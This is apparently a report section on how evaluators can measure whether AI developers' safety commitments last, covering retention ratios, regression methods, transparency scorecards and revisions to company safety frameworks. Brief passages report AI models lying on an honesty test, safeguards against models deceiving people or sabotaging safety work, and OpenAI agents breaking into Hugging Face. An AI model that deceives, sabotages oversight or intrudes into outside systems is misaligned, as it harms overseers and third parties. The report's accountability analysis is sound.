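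An evaluator who wants to catch it needs the hours spent on all safety work, plus a prediction of how many hours each kind should need. The number of models in use is a reasonable basis for predicting monitoring hours, and the number of new models is a reasonable basis for predicting evaluation hours. Roychowdhury could compare each company with many others in its industry. There are too few large AI developers for that, so an evaluator will usually have to compare a developer with its own earlier records.

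### A scale of structural depth

Subtracting one-offs works when the target is a number. Many safety commitments have no numerical target, and for those a scale that the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office used in 2007 is more helpful. The office rated the structural conditions attached to IMF loans, which concern a country's laws and institutions, for "structural depth", or how much lasting change would follow if the borrower met them.

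The lowest level covered conditions that change nothing by themselves, such as preparing a plan. The middle level covered single measures that may have a real and immediate effect but need further steps to make it last. The top level covered lasting changes to institutions, which often required a new law. Borrowers often missed the dates, but because few conditions were at the top level, even perfect compliance would have produced less lasting reform than the number of conditions implied.

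The scale needs little adaptation.

| Level | Safety example | What happens to the next model if nobody takes a new decision | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | The company publishes a plan to test every new model | Nothing | The document and its date |
| Single action | An outside firm tests three models | Nobody tests it | Dated results or a signed contract |
| Standing rule with staff and budget | No release without a signed test result, and a team funded to produce it | The team tests it, or the company holds the release | The rule, the posts and budget for the coming year, and a case in which the rule applied |

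The third column is the quickest way to place a measure. A rule that nobody is assigned to carry out belongs at the bottom of the table, however it is worded, because the next model will go untested, as it would under a plan.

The White House accord's December milestones fall at different levels of this scale. Announcing a process for internal controls is a plan. Hiring an auditor is a single action, unless the contract covers future models. Minimum internal standards could reach the top level if the companies fund people to apply them. An evaluator who counted all three as "met" in January would hide these differences.

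A measure can be important without being deep. Cancelling one dangerous training run is a single action, but it might matter more than a well-funded rule about paperwork. Measures at the top level can also end, since a company can cancel a rule or cut a team. But someone has to decide to end them, and that decision can leave a trace in a budget or a revised policy, whereas a one-off contract expires without a new decision.

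### The pauses of 2026

The scale is a useful check on several measures that attracted much attention. OpenAI paused training in August 2026 and again in September. Anthropic halted its tests of models' hacking abilities (cyber evaluations), paused some training environments, and reassigned about 150 engineers. The companies announced these measures as temporary.

A temporary pause is a one-off measure. A company that stops training to repair its safeguards and resumes once they work has done what it announced, unless it promised to stay stopped for longer. If a training run starts late and then goes ahead in full, the training has been deferred, and the safety gain comes from what the company did during the delay.

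So the record needs to include both the date each pause ended and the controls in force afterwards. The restart date alone doesn't show whether a company rebuilt its safeguards or waited for the attention to pass.

| Measure | Level as announced | What would have to remain for a lasting change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pauses | Single action | A rule that training of this kind can't start until named safeguards work, and someone with authority to stop it | The dated rule, and the record of a later run that it delayed or stopped |
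| Anthropic's halted cyber evaluations | Single action | A check, before every evaluation, that the model can't reach outside systems | Signed checks for evaluations after the restart |
| Anthropic's paused training environments | Single action | A review that each environment must pass before use, including new ones | The list of environments, with review dates and refusals |
| Anthropic's reassigned engineers | Single action | Permanent posts, or tools that work without the extra staff | Next year's headcount and budget, and a named owner for each tool |

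The announcements alone support at most the middle level. An evaluator who has only a statement that work has resumed "with additional safeguards" should enter "single action taken, lasting controls not shown". If the company later publishes the rule and a case in which the rule delayed a run, the evaluator should move the entry up and give the change its own date.

An evaluator needs the stated cause of each of OpenAI's two pauses before counting the second one for or against the company. If the controls that the company introduced after August covered the problem that led to the September pause, then they failed or staff did not apply them. If the problem was new, the second pause is weaker evidence against those controls, and it may even be a sign that the company had become quicker to stop.

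Anthropic's halted evaluations need more care than the other measures because the halt prevents models from harming outsiders during a test but also means that the company learns less about what its models can do. If Anthropic had promised to run such evaluations before each release, the halt would also put that promise at risk. Until the evaluations resume, the Commission's lopsided principle applies, and the evaluator should check whether the company has released any models since the halt.

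The number of engineers doesn't by itself show how much of the increase in safety work is new or will last. If all 150 return to their old teams but leave behind an automatic block on unreviewed environments, the extra staffing was a one-off and the block may last. If 20 stay in permanent posts, that part of the staffing has lasted too. Engineers who had been building products add to the company's safety work, but if some had been maintaining its monitoring systems, part of the increase is only a transfer from one kind of safety work to another. The hours spent on each kind would show how much.

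## Measuring how much of an improvement remains

If 20 of the 150 engineers whom Anthropic reassigned were still in safety posts a year later, about 13% of the extra staffing would remain. That figure is a retention ratio, the part of an improvement over the baseline that remains after a stated time:

retention ratio = later improvement over the baseline ÷ improvement over the baseline at the deadline

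Suppose a company normally completes 10 evaluations a month. It completes 22 in the month of its deadline, and a year later it is completing 14 a month. The improvement has fallen from 12 to 4, so the retention ratio after twelve months is 4 ÷ 12, or 33%. A ratio of 0% means the company is back at its old level, and a ratio above 100% means it has kept improving. A negative ratio means it now does less than it would have done without the commitment, which can happen for a few months after a pull-forward.

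A low ratio shows that an improvement faded, but not why. The company may have moved work across the deadline, which the shift share would reveal. Or it may have let a contract lapse or become less careful once an assessor left.

The ratio also doesn't show the size of the improvement. A company that raises its testing rate from 50% of models to 52% and stays there has a ratio of 100%. Another that goes from 50% to 90% and slips back to 70% has a ratio of 50%, even though it ends up testing a much larger share of its models. The evaluator should report the improvement in its original units, here percentage points, next to the ratio.

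The baseline can also change. Suppose the second company would now be testing 60% of its models even without a commitment, because it bought faster software for unrelated reasons. Its later improvement is then 10 points instead of 20, and the ratio falls to 25%. An evaluator who uses the old baseline for both dates wrongly attributes the 10 points gained from the software to the commitment.

### Beijing's air after the 2008 Olympics

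China spent more than $10 billion cleaning Beijing's air before the city hosted the Olympics in August 2008. It closed or moved factories, converted coal furnaces and, for two months, kept half the city's cars off the road each day. In *The Promise of Beijing*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2011) estimated how much the air improved and how long the improvement lasted. They used the official air pollution index, which runs from 0 to 500, with higher values for dirtier air. Their baseline was the 18 months before China set up the organising committee for the Games in December 2001.

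| Period | Estimated index | Improvement over the baseline | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 109.01 | – | – |
| During the Games | 76.69 | 32.32 | 100% |
| First month after | 82.52 | 26.49 | 82% |
| Months 2–3 | 90.51 | 18.50 | 57% |
| Months 4–6 | 82.57 | 26.44 | 82% |
| Months 7–10 | 96.68 | 12.33 | 38% |
| Months 11–13 | 96.29 | 12.72 | 39% |

The improvement did not fade steadily, so a single check could have misled an evaluator. One who checked only in the third month would have found 57% of the improvement remaining, and one who checked only in the fifth would have found 82%. *The promise of Beijing* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2013), the published version of the study, suggests that many businesses had cut back during the Games and had to catch up before the end of the year, though it calls this speculation. If this is right, part of the clean air in August was a timing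 shift.

Apart from the baseline, the index figures in the table are estimates, and in most periods the actual readings were lower. Beijing's index averaged 54.88 during the Games, partly because Chinese cities have cleaner air in summer and air quality had been improving nationwide. To remove both effects, Chen and colleagues compared Beijing with 28 cities that had no part in the Games.

In the raw averages, Beijing's reading was 54.13 points better than its baseline during the Games and 29.39 points better a year later, which suggests a retention ratio of 54%. But the 28 other cities also improved, by 19.92 points during the Games and 17.26 a year later. Subtracting their improvement from Beijing's leaves 34.21 and 12.13 points, a ratio of 35%. The regression, which also adjusts for weather, economic growth and other differences between cities, gives 39%.

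Chen and colleagues left eight cities out of this comparison because five had hosted some of the events and three near Beijing had taken their own measures to clean the air. Counting these eight as unaffected would have lowered the estimate of Beijing's improvement during the Games from 32.3 points to 28.5. For the same reason, a developer that signed a similar pledge is a poor comparison for a company whose pledge is being studied.

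Even with nine years of daily data, the 39% figure is far from exact. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement in months 11–13 runs from about 1 point to 24, so even if the 32.32-point improvement during the Games were exact, anything from 3% to 75% of it could have remained. The published version covers the same cities and dates, but its estimates are 27.122 points during the Games and 5.555 in months 11–13, which means only about 20% remained. Both versions support the conclusion that most of the improvement had gone within about a year.

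### The satellite check and the measures that ended

Local officials had a motive to report low readings because the central government judged them partly on their number of "blue sky" days, when the index was 100 or below. Steven Andrews, a critic of the official data, had pointed out that Beijing reported many more days between 96 and 100 than between 101 and 105.

Chen and colleagues checked the index against data from two NASA satellites, which Chinese officials could not alter. The satellites measure how much light the particles in the air absorb or scatter. Their data also showed an improvement that later faded, so they concluded that the improvement was real but temporary.

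The two measures differ on the timing and amount of improvement. The satellites recorded no clear improvement during the Games. In the published version, the satellite improvement was largest four to six months afterwards, and in the last two periods it was still 60% and 71% of that peak. One likely reason for the difference is that the satellites measure the whole depth of the atmosphere, where particles can linger, while the index measures air near the ground. An evaluator could not use the satellite data to calculate a retention ratio from the Games onwards, because the denominator would be close to zero. An independent measure can therefore confirm a change but still be a poor guide to how much of it lasted.

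The fade also fits what officials did after the Games. The rule that took half the cars off the road ended on 20 September 2008, and a weaker rule then kept each car off the road one weekday a week. Twenty factories that had stopped work for the same two months could restart. Four others officially closed for good, though one of them, a large steelworks, did not stop all production until the end of 2010.

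Chen and colleagues cite work by Brian Viard and Shihe Fu, who found that the strict traffic rule lowered the index by 19% and the weaker rule by 7%. On those figures, the weaker rule would preserve about 37% of the strict rule's effect. If an AI company announces several safety measures at once, the evaluator should record when each one ends, because the ratio for the whole package may be low either because staff stopped following the rules or because the company replaced a strict rule with a mild one.

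### Interrupted time-series regression

A retention ratio needs an estimate of what would have happened anyway, at the deadline and afterwards. Interrupted time-series regression provides one by fitting a line to the months before the deadline and measuring how later months depart from it. For a company's testing rate, the equation is:

rate in month t = a + (b × t) + (c × after) + (d × months since deadline) + (e × pulse) + error

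"After" is 0 before the deadline month and 1 from that month on. "Months since deadline" is 0 up to and including the deadline month, then rises by 1 each month. "Pulse" is 1 only in the deadline month. The last column of the table gives values for an invented company with a deadline in month 13.

| Coefficient | What it measures | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| a | Starting level | 40% |
| b | Prior trend, the monthly change already under way | +1 point |
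| c | Lasting change in level from the deadline onwards | +15 points |
| d | Change in slope, by which the improvement grows or fades each month | −0.5 points |
| e | Temporary pulse in the deadline month | +20 points |

In month 13, the prior trend alone would have brought the rate to 40 + 13 = 53%. The change in level adds 15 points and the pulse adds 20, so the company reports 88%. Twelve months later, the trend alone would have brought the rate to 65%. The change in level still adds 15 points, but the change in slope subtracts 6, so the actual rate is 74%. The improvement has shrunk from 35 points to 9, a retention ratio of 26%.

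The coefficients also give the ratio directly. After k months it is:

retention ratio = (c + d × k) ÷ (c + e)

Ignoring the prior trend would inflate this result to more than twice the correct figure. The company tested 52% of its models in month 12, and using that as a fixed baseline would give (74 − 52) ÷ (88 − 52), or 61%. The trend mattered in Beijing too. When Chen and colleagues allowed each city its own trend in a simpler version of their regression, the average improvement over the 13 months after the Games rose from 45% to 55% of the improvement during the Games.

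The pattern of coefficients helps identify what the company did. A lasting change shows up mainly in c. A burst of outside testing that ends with the deadline month shows up in e alone. A practice that starts well and then decays has a positive c and a negative d. A pull-forward requires an extra term for the dip in the months just after the deadline. Without that term, the regression attributes part of the dip to a change in level or slope, and the estimate of the lasting change is wrong.

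The straight lines are an approximation that fails if extended too far. With these values, the trend alone would pass 100% after five years, and the formula would give a negative ratio after about 30 months. The evaluator should calculate the ratio only for months with data.

### How many observations the regression needs

The equation has five coefficients, so it needs at least five observations, two before the deadline month and three from that month on. But with exactly five, it fits any data perfectly, so the error can't be estimated. If the only result after the promise is the one in the deadline month, the regression can't separate a lasting change (c) from a pulse (e), however many earlier months there are.

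The number of earlier months determines how well the evaluator knows the baseline. If results typically vary around the trend by s, and each month's variation is independent of the last, the typical error in a baseline projected h months past the last of n earlier observations is:

error = s × √(1/n + 12 × (h + (n − 1)/2)² ÷ (n × (n² − 1)))

If a testing rate varies by 5 points, a projection six months ahead has a typical error of about 17 points with four earlier months of data, about 5 with 12 months, and about 3 with 24. The invented company's improvement six months after the deadline is 12 points, so four earlier months would be too few to measure it and 12 would be barely enough.

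A sensible minimum for monthly data is therefore 12 observations on each side of the deadline, which also covers every season once. More are needed if busy months tend to follow busy months, because each month then adds less new information. For the same reason, splitting the year into weeks increases the information by less than it increases the number of observations.

### Comparison groups and unrelated events

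A regression on a single company's data assumes that nothing else changed at the deadline. Adding a comparison group relaxes that assumption, as it did for the car purchases.

Chen and colleagues used this approach in Beijing. Their regression gave each city its own level and trend, and each date an effect common to all the cities. A national policy that cleaned the air everywhere would therefore not count as an effect of the Games. They found the dip in months 2–3 because they estimated the improvement separately for each period after the Games instead of fitting a single line to its decline.

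A comparison group is useful only if it would have followed the same path as the company. Chen and colleagues tested this on data from before December 2001. Beijing passed only after they adjusted for each city's economic conditions as well as its trend. In the published version, they concede that such tests are difficult with only a year and a half of earlier data when each city is allowed its own trend.

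Laws are likely to confound estimates of the effects of AI commitments. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. If a company had promised to publish more about its data by the same day, a regression on that company alone would combine the effects of the promise and the law in one coefficient. The retention ratio would probably be high because the legal duty continues. Comparing the company with a developer that made no promise would largely remove the law's effect, but only if that developer also sells in Europe and is therefore subject to the law.

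### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a repeated public scorecard, seems to provide the data needed for a retention ratio. It scores developers of foundation models, the large models on which companies build chatbots and other products, on 100 yes-or-no indicators. These track what each company discloses about how it builds its flagship model, the model itself, and how people use it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports average scores of 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025.

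By those figures, 3.69 points of the 21-point improvement in 2024 remained a year later, or 18%, but the three averages measure different things.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 40.69 |
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Who gathered the information | The researchers | The companies | The companies for 7, the researchers for 6 |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new |

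Much of the 2024 improvement came from reports that companies wrote for the index. The researchers relied on public information in 2023, but in 2024 they asked each company for a report, and the companies disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators on average. For AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer, this new information accounted for about half of their points. Some of it was substantial, such as the computing power used for training, while some only clarified existing practice, such as statements from several companies that they did not use human labour to create training data.

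These disclosures were real, but a company has to write a new report for each new flagship model, so a report is a one-off measure unless the company has made reporting part of every release. In 2025 the researchers contacted 23 companies and only seven submitted reports, half as many as the year before. One company that declined said its team was too busy.

The researchers compiled the other six reports themselves, with help from an AI agent, and could have missed disclosures that a company would have pointed out. Contact with companies made a large difference in 2025, when they clarified or added to their disclosures after seeing their first scores and the average rose by 9.71 points.

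The indicators also changed in 2025, and many became stricter. A company could previously earn a point for a vague description of what its model could do, but now it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model for. Other changes made points easier to earn. For several kinds of training data, a company now had to name only its five largest sources. A company could therefore gain or lose points without changing anything it published.

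The choice of companies matters just as much. Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI entered the index in 2025, and all three scored below average. Without them, the 2025 average is 45.7, and the apparent retention ratio rises from 18% to 41%. The 41% isn't a clean ratio either, but the size of the jump shows that the original 18% is weak evidence about any company's conduct.

### Comparing the same companies and indicators

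Changes in individual scores are somewhat more informative. From 2024 to 2025, Amazon lost 2 points, Google 6, OpenAI 14 and Meta 29, about half its score. All four submitted reports in both years and faced the same new indicators in 2025. The new indicators may have suited some companies better than others, but they are unlikely to explain the whole 27-point difference between Amazon's and Meta's losses. Anthropic lost 5 points and Mistral 37, but neither submitted a report in 2025, so part of their losses could be due to the change in how the researchers gathered the information.

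The strongest evidence of a reversal comes from individual disclosures. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported that training its model had taken 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations and between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours of energy, and it estimated the carbon emissions. In 2025 it disclosed none of the three for its flagship, Jamba 1.6. A missed document is an unlikely explanation because the company wrote its own report both times, and new wording is unlikely because Wan and colleagues describe the computing indicators as largely unchanged.

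AI21 Labs may have had a reason, since it rents computing power from outside providers that may hold some of the figures. But under the 2025 rules, a company could still earn a point by saying it lacked such information and naming the provider that had it. An evaluator should ask AI21 Labs what changed before drawing conclusions about its motives.

Even without these disclosures, AI21 Labs scored 66 in 2025, far above its 25 in 2023. Both the totals and the individual disclosures are needed to see that the company improved over those two years but dropped three disclosures it had made in 2024.

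The index can also prompt the disclosures it counts. In Wang and colleagues' scoring, 11 of 16 companies got zero for protecting model weights. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies disclosed such measures, and Wan and colleagues attribute part of the difference to new disclosures that the index prompted. To learn whether this improvement lasts, an evaluator would have to check the next flagship models from the same companies, including any companies that stop submitting reports.

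A like-for-like ratio needs the individual indicators instead of the averages:

1. List the indicators that a company satisfied in 2024 but not in 2023.
2. Set aside those whose wording later changed, or score the 2025 documents again under the old wording.
3. Count how many of the rest the company still satisfied in 2025 for its new flagship.
4. Divide that count by the number of comparable indicators, and report separately how many were not comparable.

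Suppose a company newly satisfied 16 indicators in 2024. The researchers later reworded 6 of them, and the company still satisfied 7 of the other 10, so its retention ratio on the comparable indicators is 70%. The ratio for all 16 would be 44% (7 ÷ 16) if the company had dropped the disclosures for all 6 reworded indicators, and 81% (13 ÷ 16) if it had kept them all. The evaluator should publish that range with the 70%. The same method works for other repeated scorecards, such as the AI Safety Index.

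## Checking whether the commitment itself changed

A company's retention ratio can stay at 100% because the company rewrote its promise between the two measurements, for example from "every new model" to "every major new model". So an evaluator has to check the wording of the promise as well as the company's conduct.

### Comparing versions and scoring conduct twice

The check has four steps:

1. Set the dated versions side by side and match each old clause with the new clause on the same subject, even if the company has moved it to another document.
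2. Mark each change as stricter, looser, clearer or removed.
3. Score the company's conduct against the original text and again against the current text.
4. Publish both scores, with the date of each change and the company's reason for it.

To choose a mark, the evaluator can compare the conduct each version allows. A clause is looser if it allows something the old text forbade, and stricter if it forbids something the old text allowed or has no predecessor. "Clearer" applies only when both versions allow the same conduct and the new wording settles a doubt. Companies tend to describe their changes as clarifications, so where people dispute what the old wording required, the evaluator should score the clause under each reading.

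Suppose a company publishes a safety framework in January and revises it in September. Over the next twelve months it releases eight models, classes five as major, and tests those five. The table scores the company's conduct in those twelve months against both versions of the framework.

| January text | September text | Change | Score on January text | Score on September text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
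| Test every new model before release | Test every major new model before release | Looser | 5 of 8 | 5 of 5 |
| Retest the flagship every three months | Retest the flagship every six months | Looser | 2 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Publish test results within 30 days of release | Publish test results on the day of release | Stricter | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Withhold any model above the risk limit | No such clause | Removed | 0 of 1 | Not applicable |

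The company's conduct fully met one of the four January clauses (25%), and the same conduct fully met two of the three September clauses (67%). The lower score measures how far the company's practice now is from the promise people first relied on. It doesn't show a breach, because the January text no longer applied. Only the January text counts for anything the company did before September.

The percentages weight all clauses equally, though some matter more than others. In this example, the company released a model that exceeded its former risk limit, and the September score doesn't reflect this. The evaluator should therefore publish the rows as well as the totals.

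### Climate targets that disappeared

Companies have been setting public climate targets for long enough that researchers can count how many disappeared before their due date. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) followed 1,041 companies that promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. They used the companies' own answers to an annual survey by CDP, the largest source of corporate climate disclosures, and excluded companies that had stopped answering it.

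| Outcome | Definition | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved | The company reported the target as met | 633 | 60.8% |
| Failed | The company still reported the target in 2021 but had not met it | 88 | 8.5% |
| Disappeared | The company stopped reporting the target before 2021 without having met it | 320 | 30.7% |

Of the 721 targets with a reported outcome, 633 (88%) succeeded. Including the targets that disappeared lowers the success rate to 61%.

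Some companies replaced a missing target with a more ambitious one for a later year, so a missing target isn't always a hidden failure. Finnair didn't mention its 2020 target in its financial statements when 2020 arrived, but by then it had set two others, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). Jiang and colleagues found no significant difference in emission cuts between companies whose targets disappeared and companies that achieved theirs. But when the missing target was for a company's total emissions, they could calculate the result, and 63.2% of those companies would have missed it. The pandemic explains little, since only 15% of the disappearances happened in 2020.

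Jiang and colleagues found no significant reaction to missed targets in share prices, shareholder proposals, the tone of media coverage or environmental ratings, except that one rating agency gave a lower score to companies that had missed an easy target. The press reported on three of the 88 failures and on none of the disappearances. Announcing a target, however, had improved companies' media coverage and ratings.

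The three companies in the news were FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, and all three had admitted the failure in their own sustainability reports. Companies with failed targets admitted the failure in only 26 of the 78 reports the researchers could find. The press may therefore punish candid companies and overlook the rest. An evaluator who covers only the revisions that AI companies announce would do the same.

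Targets disappeared more often in countries that require environmental disclosure. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure may lose less by dropping a target than by missing it. They also say that achievement figures may be less reliable where the law doesn't require disclosure. The first explanation would be a bad sign for laws such as California's SB 53, which penalize companies for breaking their own safety frameworks.

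The study is limited because the companies reported their own progress, and those with 2020 targets were larger and had better environmental records than others in the survey. Announcing a target may also cost companies more than the study suggests. In a later working paper, *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) examined 2,417 announcements and found that share prices fell, especially when the company's disclosures were credible. This suggests that investors take at least some of these targets seriously.

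### Anthropic's pause commitment

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, with version 3.0. Earlier versions described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, which implied a pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Williams and Freund compared the old and new policies in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. The table sorts the main differences they found by the marks above, with details from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

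| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause if safeguards are inadequate, unless competitors lack equivalent ones | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors | Looser |
| Protecting model weights from theft by states | Required once models reach a higher level of capability | A recommendation to the whole industry | Looser |
| Existing safeguards, known as ASL-3 | Required, with the same exception for competitors | Kept whatever competitors do | Stricter |
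| First threshold for automating AI research | A model that can do the work of an entry-level researcher | A model that could compress two years of AI progress into one | Looser |
| Radiological and nuclear risks | Covered | Not covered, with no reason given | Removed |
| Overall risk assessments | None required | A public Risk Report every three to six months | Stricter |
| Better safeguards at a competitor | No commitment | A significant effort to match them if the cost is comparable | Stricter |

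Williams and Freund added the last of these commitments to their analysis three weeks after the policy took effect. Readers looking for dropped commitments can easily miss new ones, which is one reason to go through every clause.

Under version 3.0, Anthropic will delay development if it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will also delay if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, and Anthropic hasn't yet matched them. In the first case, the delay can end once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. "Highly capable" currently refers to the new threshold for AI research, so neither clause applies to a less advanced model, even if it is dangerous in other ways. Anthropic itself judges whether the conditions hold.

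The size of the change in version 3.0 depends on which earlier version an evaluator compares it with. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in 2024, also allowed this if any competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The promise in version 3.0 applies in only two situations. That is a large change from the nearly unconditional promise of 2023, but a smaller one from the 2024 promise, which was already conditional. An evaluator who compares each version only with the one just before it can miss a large change made in small steps.

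Anthropic's own reason is that one company can't keep the overall risk low. It argues that if it paused while less careful developers carried on, they would set the pace of development, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen".

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic, adds an argument about honesty. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced a slowdown that was very damaging to the company, so its staff were under great pressure to conclude that no model had. Karnofsky doesn't believe they made unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the pressure. He also thinks the old policy gave people the impression that Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause, that Anthropic was responsible for that impression, and that such a promise was never a good idea.

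Critics read the same facts differently. Gallagher considers Anthropic's case the most important of the recent disputes, though not the worst, because it shows that current laws don't stop a company from weakening a commitment that has become inconvenient. Karnofsky's account of the pressure also supports the critics' point that companies shouldn't judge their own compliance.

Williams and Freund viewed the change negatively at first but later became more positive. They still think it makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without adding anything in return. They also say Anthropic could have promised more, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals, without waiting for competitors. But they had never thought an actual pause was likely, and they prefer an honest statement to a promise the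 company wouldn't keep.

On the current record, the pause clause is looser, and Anthropic has explained why. Nobody has shown that a model met the old conditions for a pause before February, so there is no breach to report, but calling the revision a mere clarification would be misleading. If a future model would have required a pause under the old text, the evaluator should report that, even if Anthropic fully complies with version 3.0.

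At Seoul, Anthropic committed to hold back any model whose risks it can't keep below set thresholds. Its revision doesn't change that commitment. Anthropic has explained its change of approach, as the Seoul text requires, but it is debatable whether signatories may also change the commitment itself. The commitment therefore needs its own entry in the record.

### A second framework for the law

Anthropic publicly supported SB 53. Shortly before the law took effect, the company published a separate document to comply with it, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Gallagher says the framework is much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy and sets out tiers of risk without committing the company to any safeguards. On this account, only the framework is legally binding, so the more detailed promises in the policy have no legal force.

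Anthropic says it separates its scaling policy from the legal document so that the policy can concentrate on the most important measures instead of covering every legal obligation, and because the law defines terms such as "catastrophic risk" in its own way. This is reasonable, since a company that operates under several laws may well need several documents. But it doesn't explain why the legal document should leave out binding safeguards that the company has already adopted voluntarily.

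An evaluator who compares only successive versions of the scaling policy would miss this problem. When a company has more than one framework, the record needs a column for the legal force of each clause, and the evaluator should look for promises that appear only in the voluntary document.

### Disputes over what an unchanged rule covers

A company can also narrow a commitment without editing it, by deciding that a particular model falls outside the rule. The three disputes below are about such decisions. The accounts of xAI and Google both come from Gallagher, a critic of the companies, so the companies' replies are known only secondhand.

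xAI's fuller framework of August 2025, which came six months after the Seoul deadline, barred the company from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the limit didn't apply because it had designed the model for coding. Gallagher objects that a dishonest model may be more dangerous in such work, since coding models often act on their own.

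xAI may be right that a test of honesty in conversation is a poor guide to a coding tool. But Gallagher mentions no exception for coding models in the framework, and a company that wants one can write it in before the release. On the text as reported, xAI broke the commitment within a week of publishing it. On xAI's reading the rule never applied, and the record should include that reading with the date when xAI first gave it. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. Gallagher calls this an honesty rate but places it just below the limit, so it is presumably the share of lies. A score so close to a limit is what Hood's threshold effect predicts, though a single score can't show that xAI was aiming for it.

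OpenAI's dispute concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released in February 2026. In the accompanying safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI treated a model as "High" in cybersecurity risk for the first time and said it was activating the associated safeguards. It called this a precaution because it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. The Midas Project then alleged that OpenAI had broken California law by omitting one set of safeguards, meant to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety work. Fortune's *OpenAI violated California's AI safety law* (2026) reported both the allegation and OpenAI's denial.

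OpenAI called the wording of its framework "ambiguous". It said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurred together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. It also said it had clarified this in the safety report. According to Gallagher, OpenAI says it has no robust way to measure this autonomy. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, two outside commentators, read the framework and concluded that it wasn't ambiguous.

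On the critics' reading, the rating alone required the safeguards, and OpenAI hadn't shown that they were in place. OpenAI read the framework as requiring them only if the model had an ability that the company couldn't reliably measure, so nobody could say whether the rule applied. Read that way, the rule might never take effect, which is a good reason to mark the clarification as "looser" unless OpenAI can produce an older document with the same interpretation. The safety report can't settle what the framework meant, because OpenAI published it with the model in dispute.

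In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the experts quoted in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) questioned whether OpenAI had properly applied the same safeguard to models in large-scale use inside the company. The break-in involved different models and a different use, so it doesn't prove that the critics were right in February.

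Google's case depends on what counts as a new model. On 12 February 2026, Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer. The update scored 84.6% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

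A Google spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When questioned further, the spokesperson added that Google had run more safety evaluations and that the results supported the launch. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed a week later with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on this newer model, but the order of the releases is weak evidence for that.

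Google's first reply, even if accurate, doesn't settle the matter, because the clause as quoted depends on what an update can do, not on its underlying model. A rise of 53 percentage points looks material. The second reply is the better defence because the clause requires new evaluations. The clause doesn't mention publishing them, so the fair entry is "evaluations claimed, not shown". Google could change that to "met" by releasing the dates and a summary of the results.

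### The AI Safety Index of July 2026

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives a broader view than these disputes of whether companies are loosening their promises. It reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached specified danger limits. Its reviewers said that OpenAI's framework now lets the company adjust requirements according to what competitors do, and that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.

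The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. It sorted the evidence into 37 indicators in six areas and gave it to seven outside experts. Each expert graded companies only in the areas that matched their expertise and chose how to weigh the indicators within each area. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the six area grades. Individual experts' grades are confidential.

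Of the 37 indicators, 35 also appeared in the previous edition, which makes the two editions easier to compare. The two new ones, on safety incidents and military use, are both in the Current Harms area. The four indicators on safety frameworks therefore remain comparable, but a change in a company's overall grade could come partly from the additions. Grades could also change because the panel gained a member, or because the same expert weighed the indicators differently this time.

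Overall grades are a poor guide to small changes. The index gives OpenAI a score of 2.28, which appears as a C in its summary table but as a C+ in the text of its results. The C is consistent with the table's grades for other companies, where a C+ starts at 2.3. OpenAI had a C+ in the previous edition, so its apparent decline depends on 0.02 of a point.

The grades also don't measure the retreat from earlier promises. Anthropic received a B− for its safety framework, the highest grade in that area, while a reviewer wrote that its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Both judgements can be right, because the grade reflects how detailed the current text is compared with other companies' texts, while the reviewer was comparing it with Anthropic's own earlier text.

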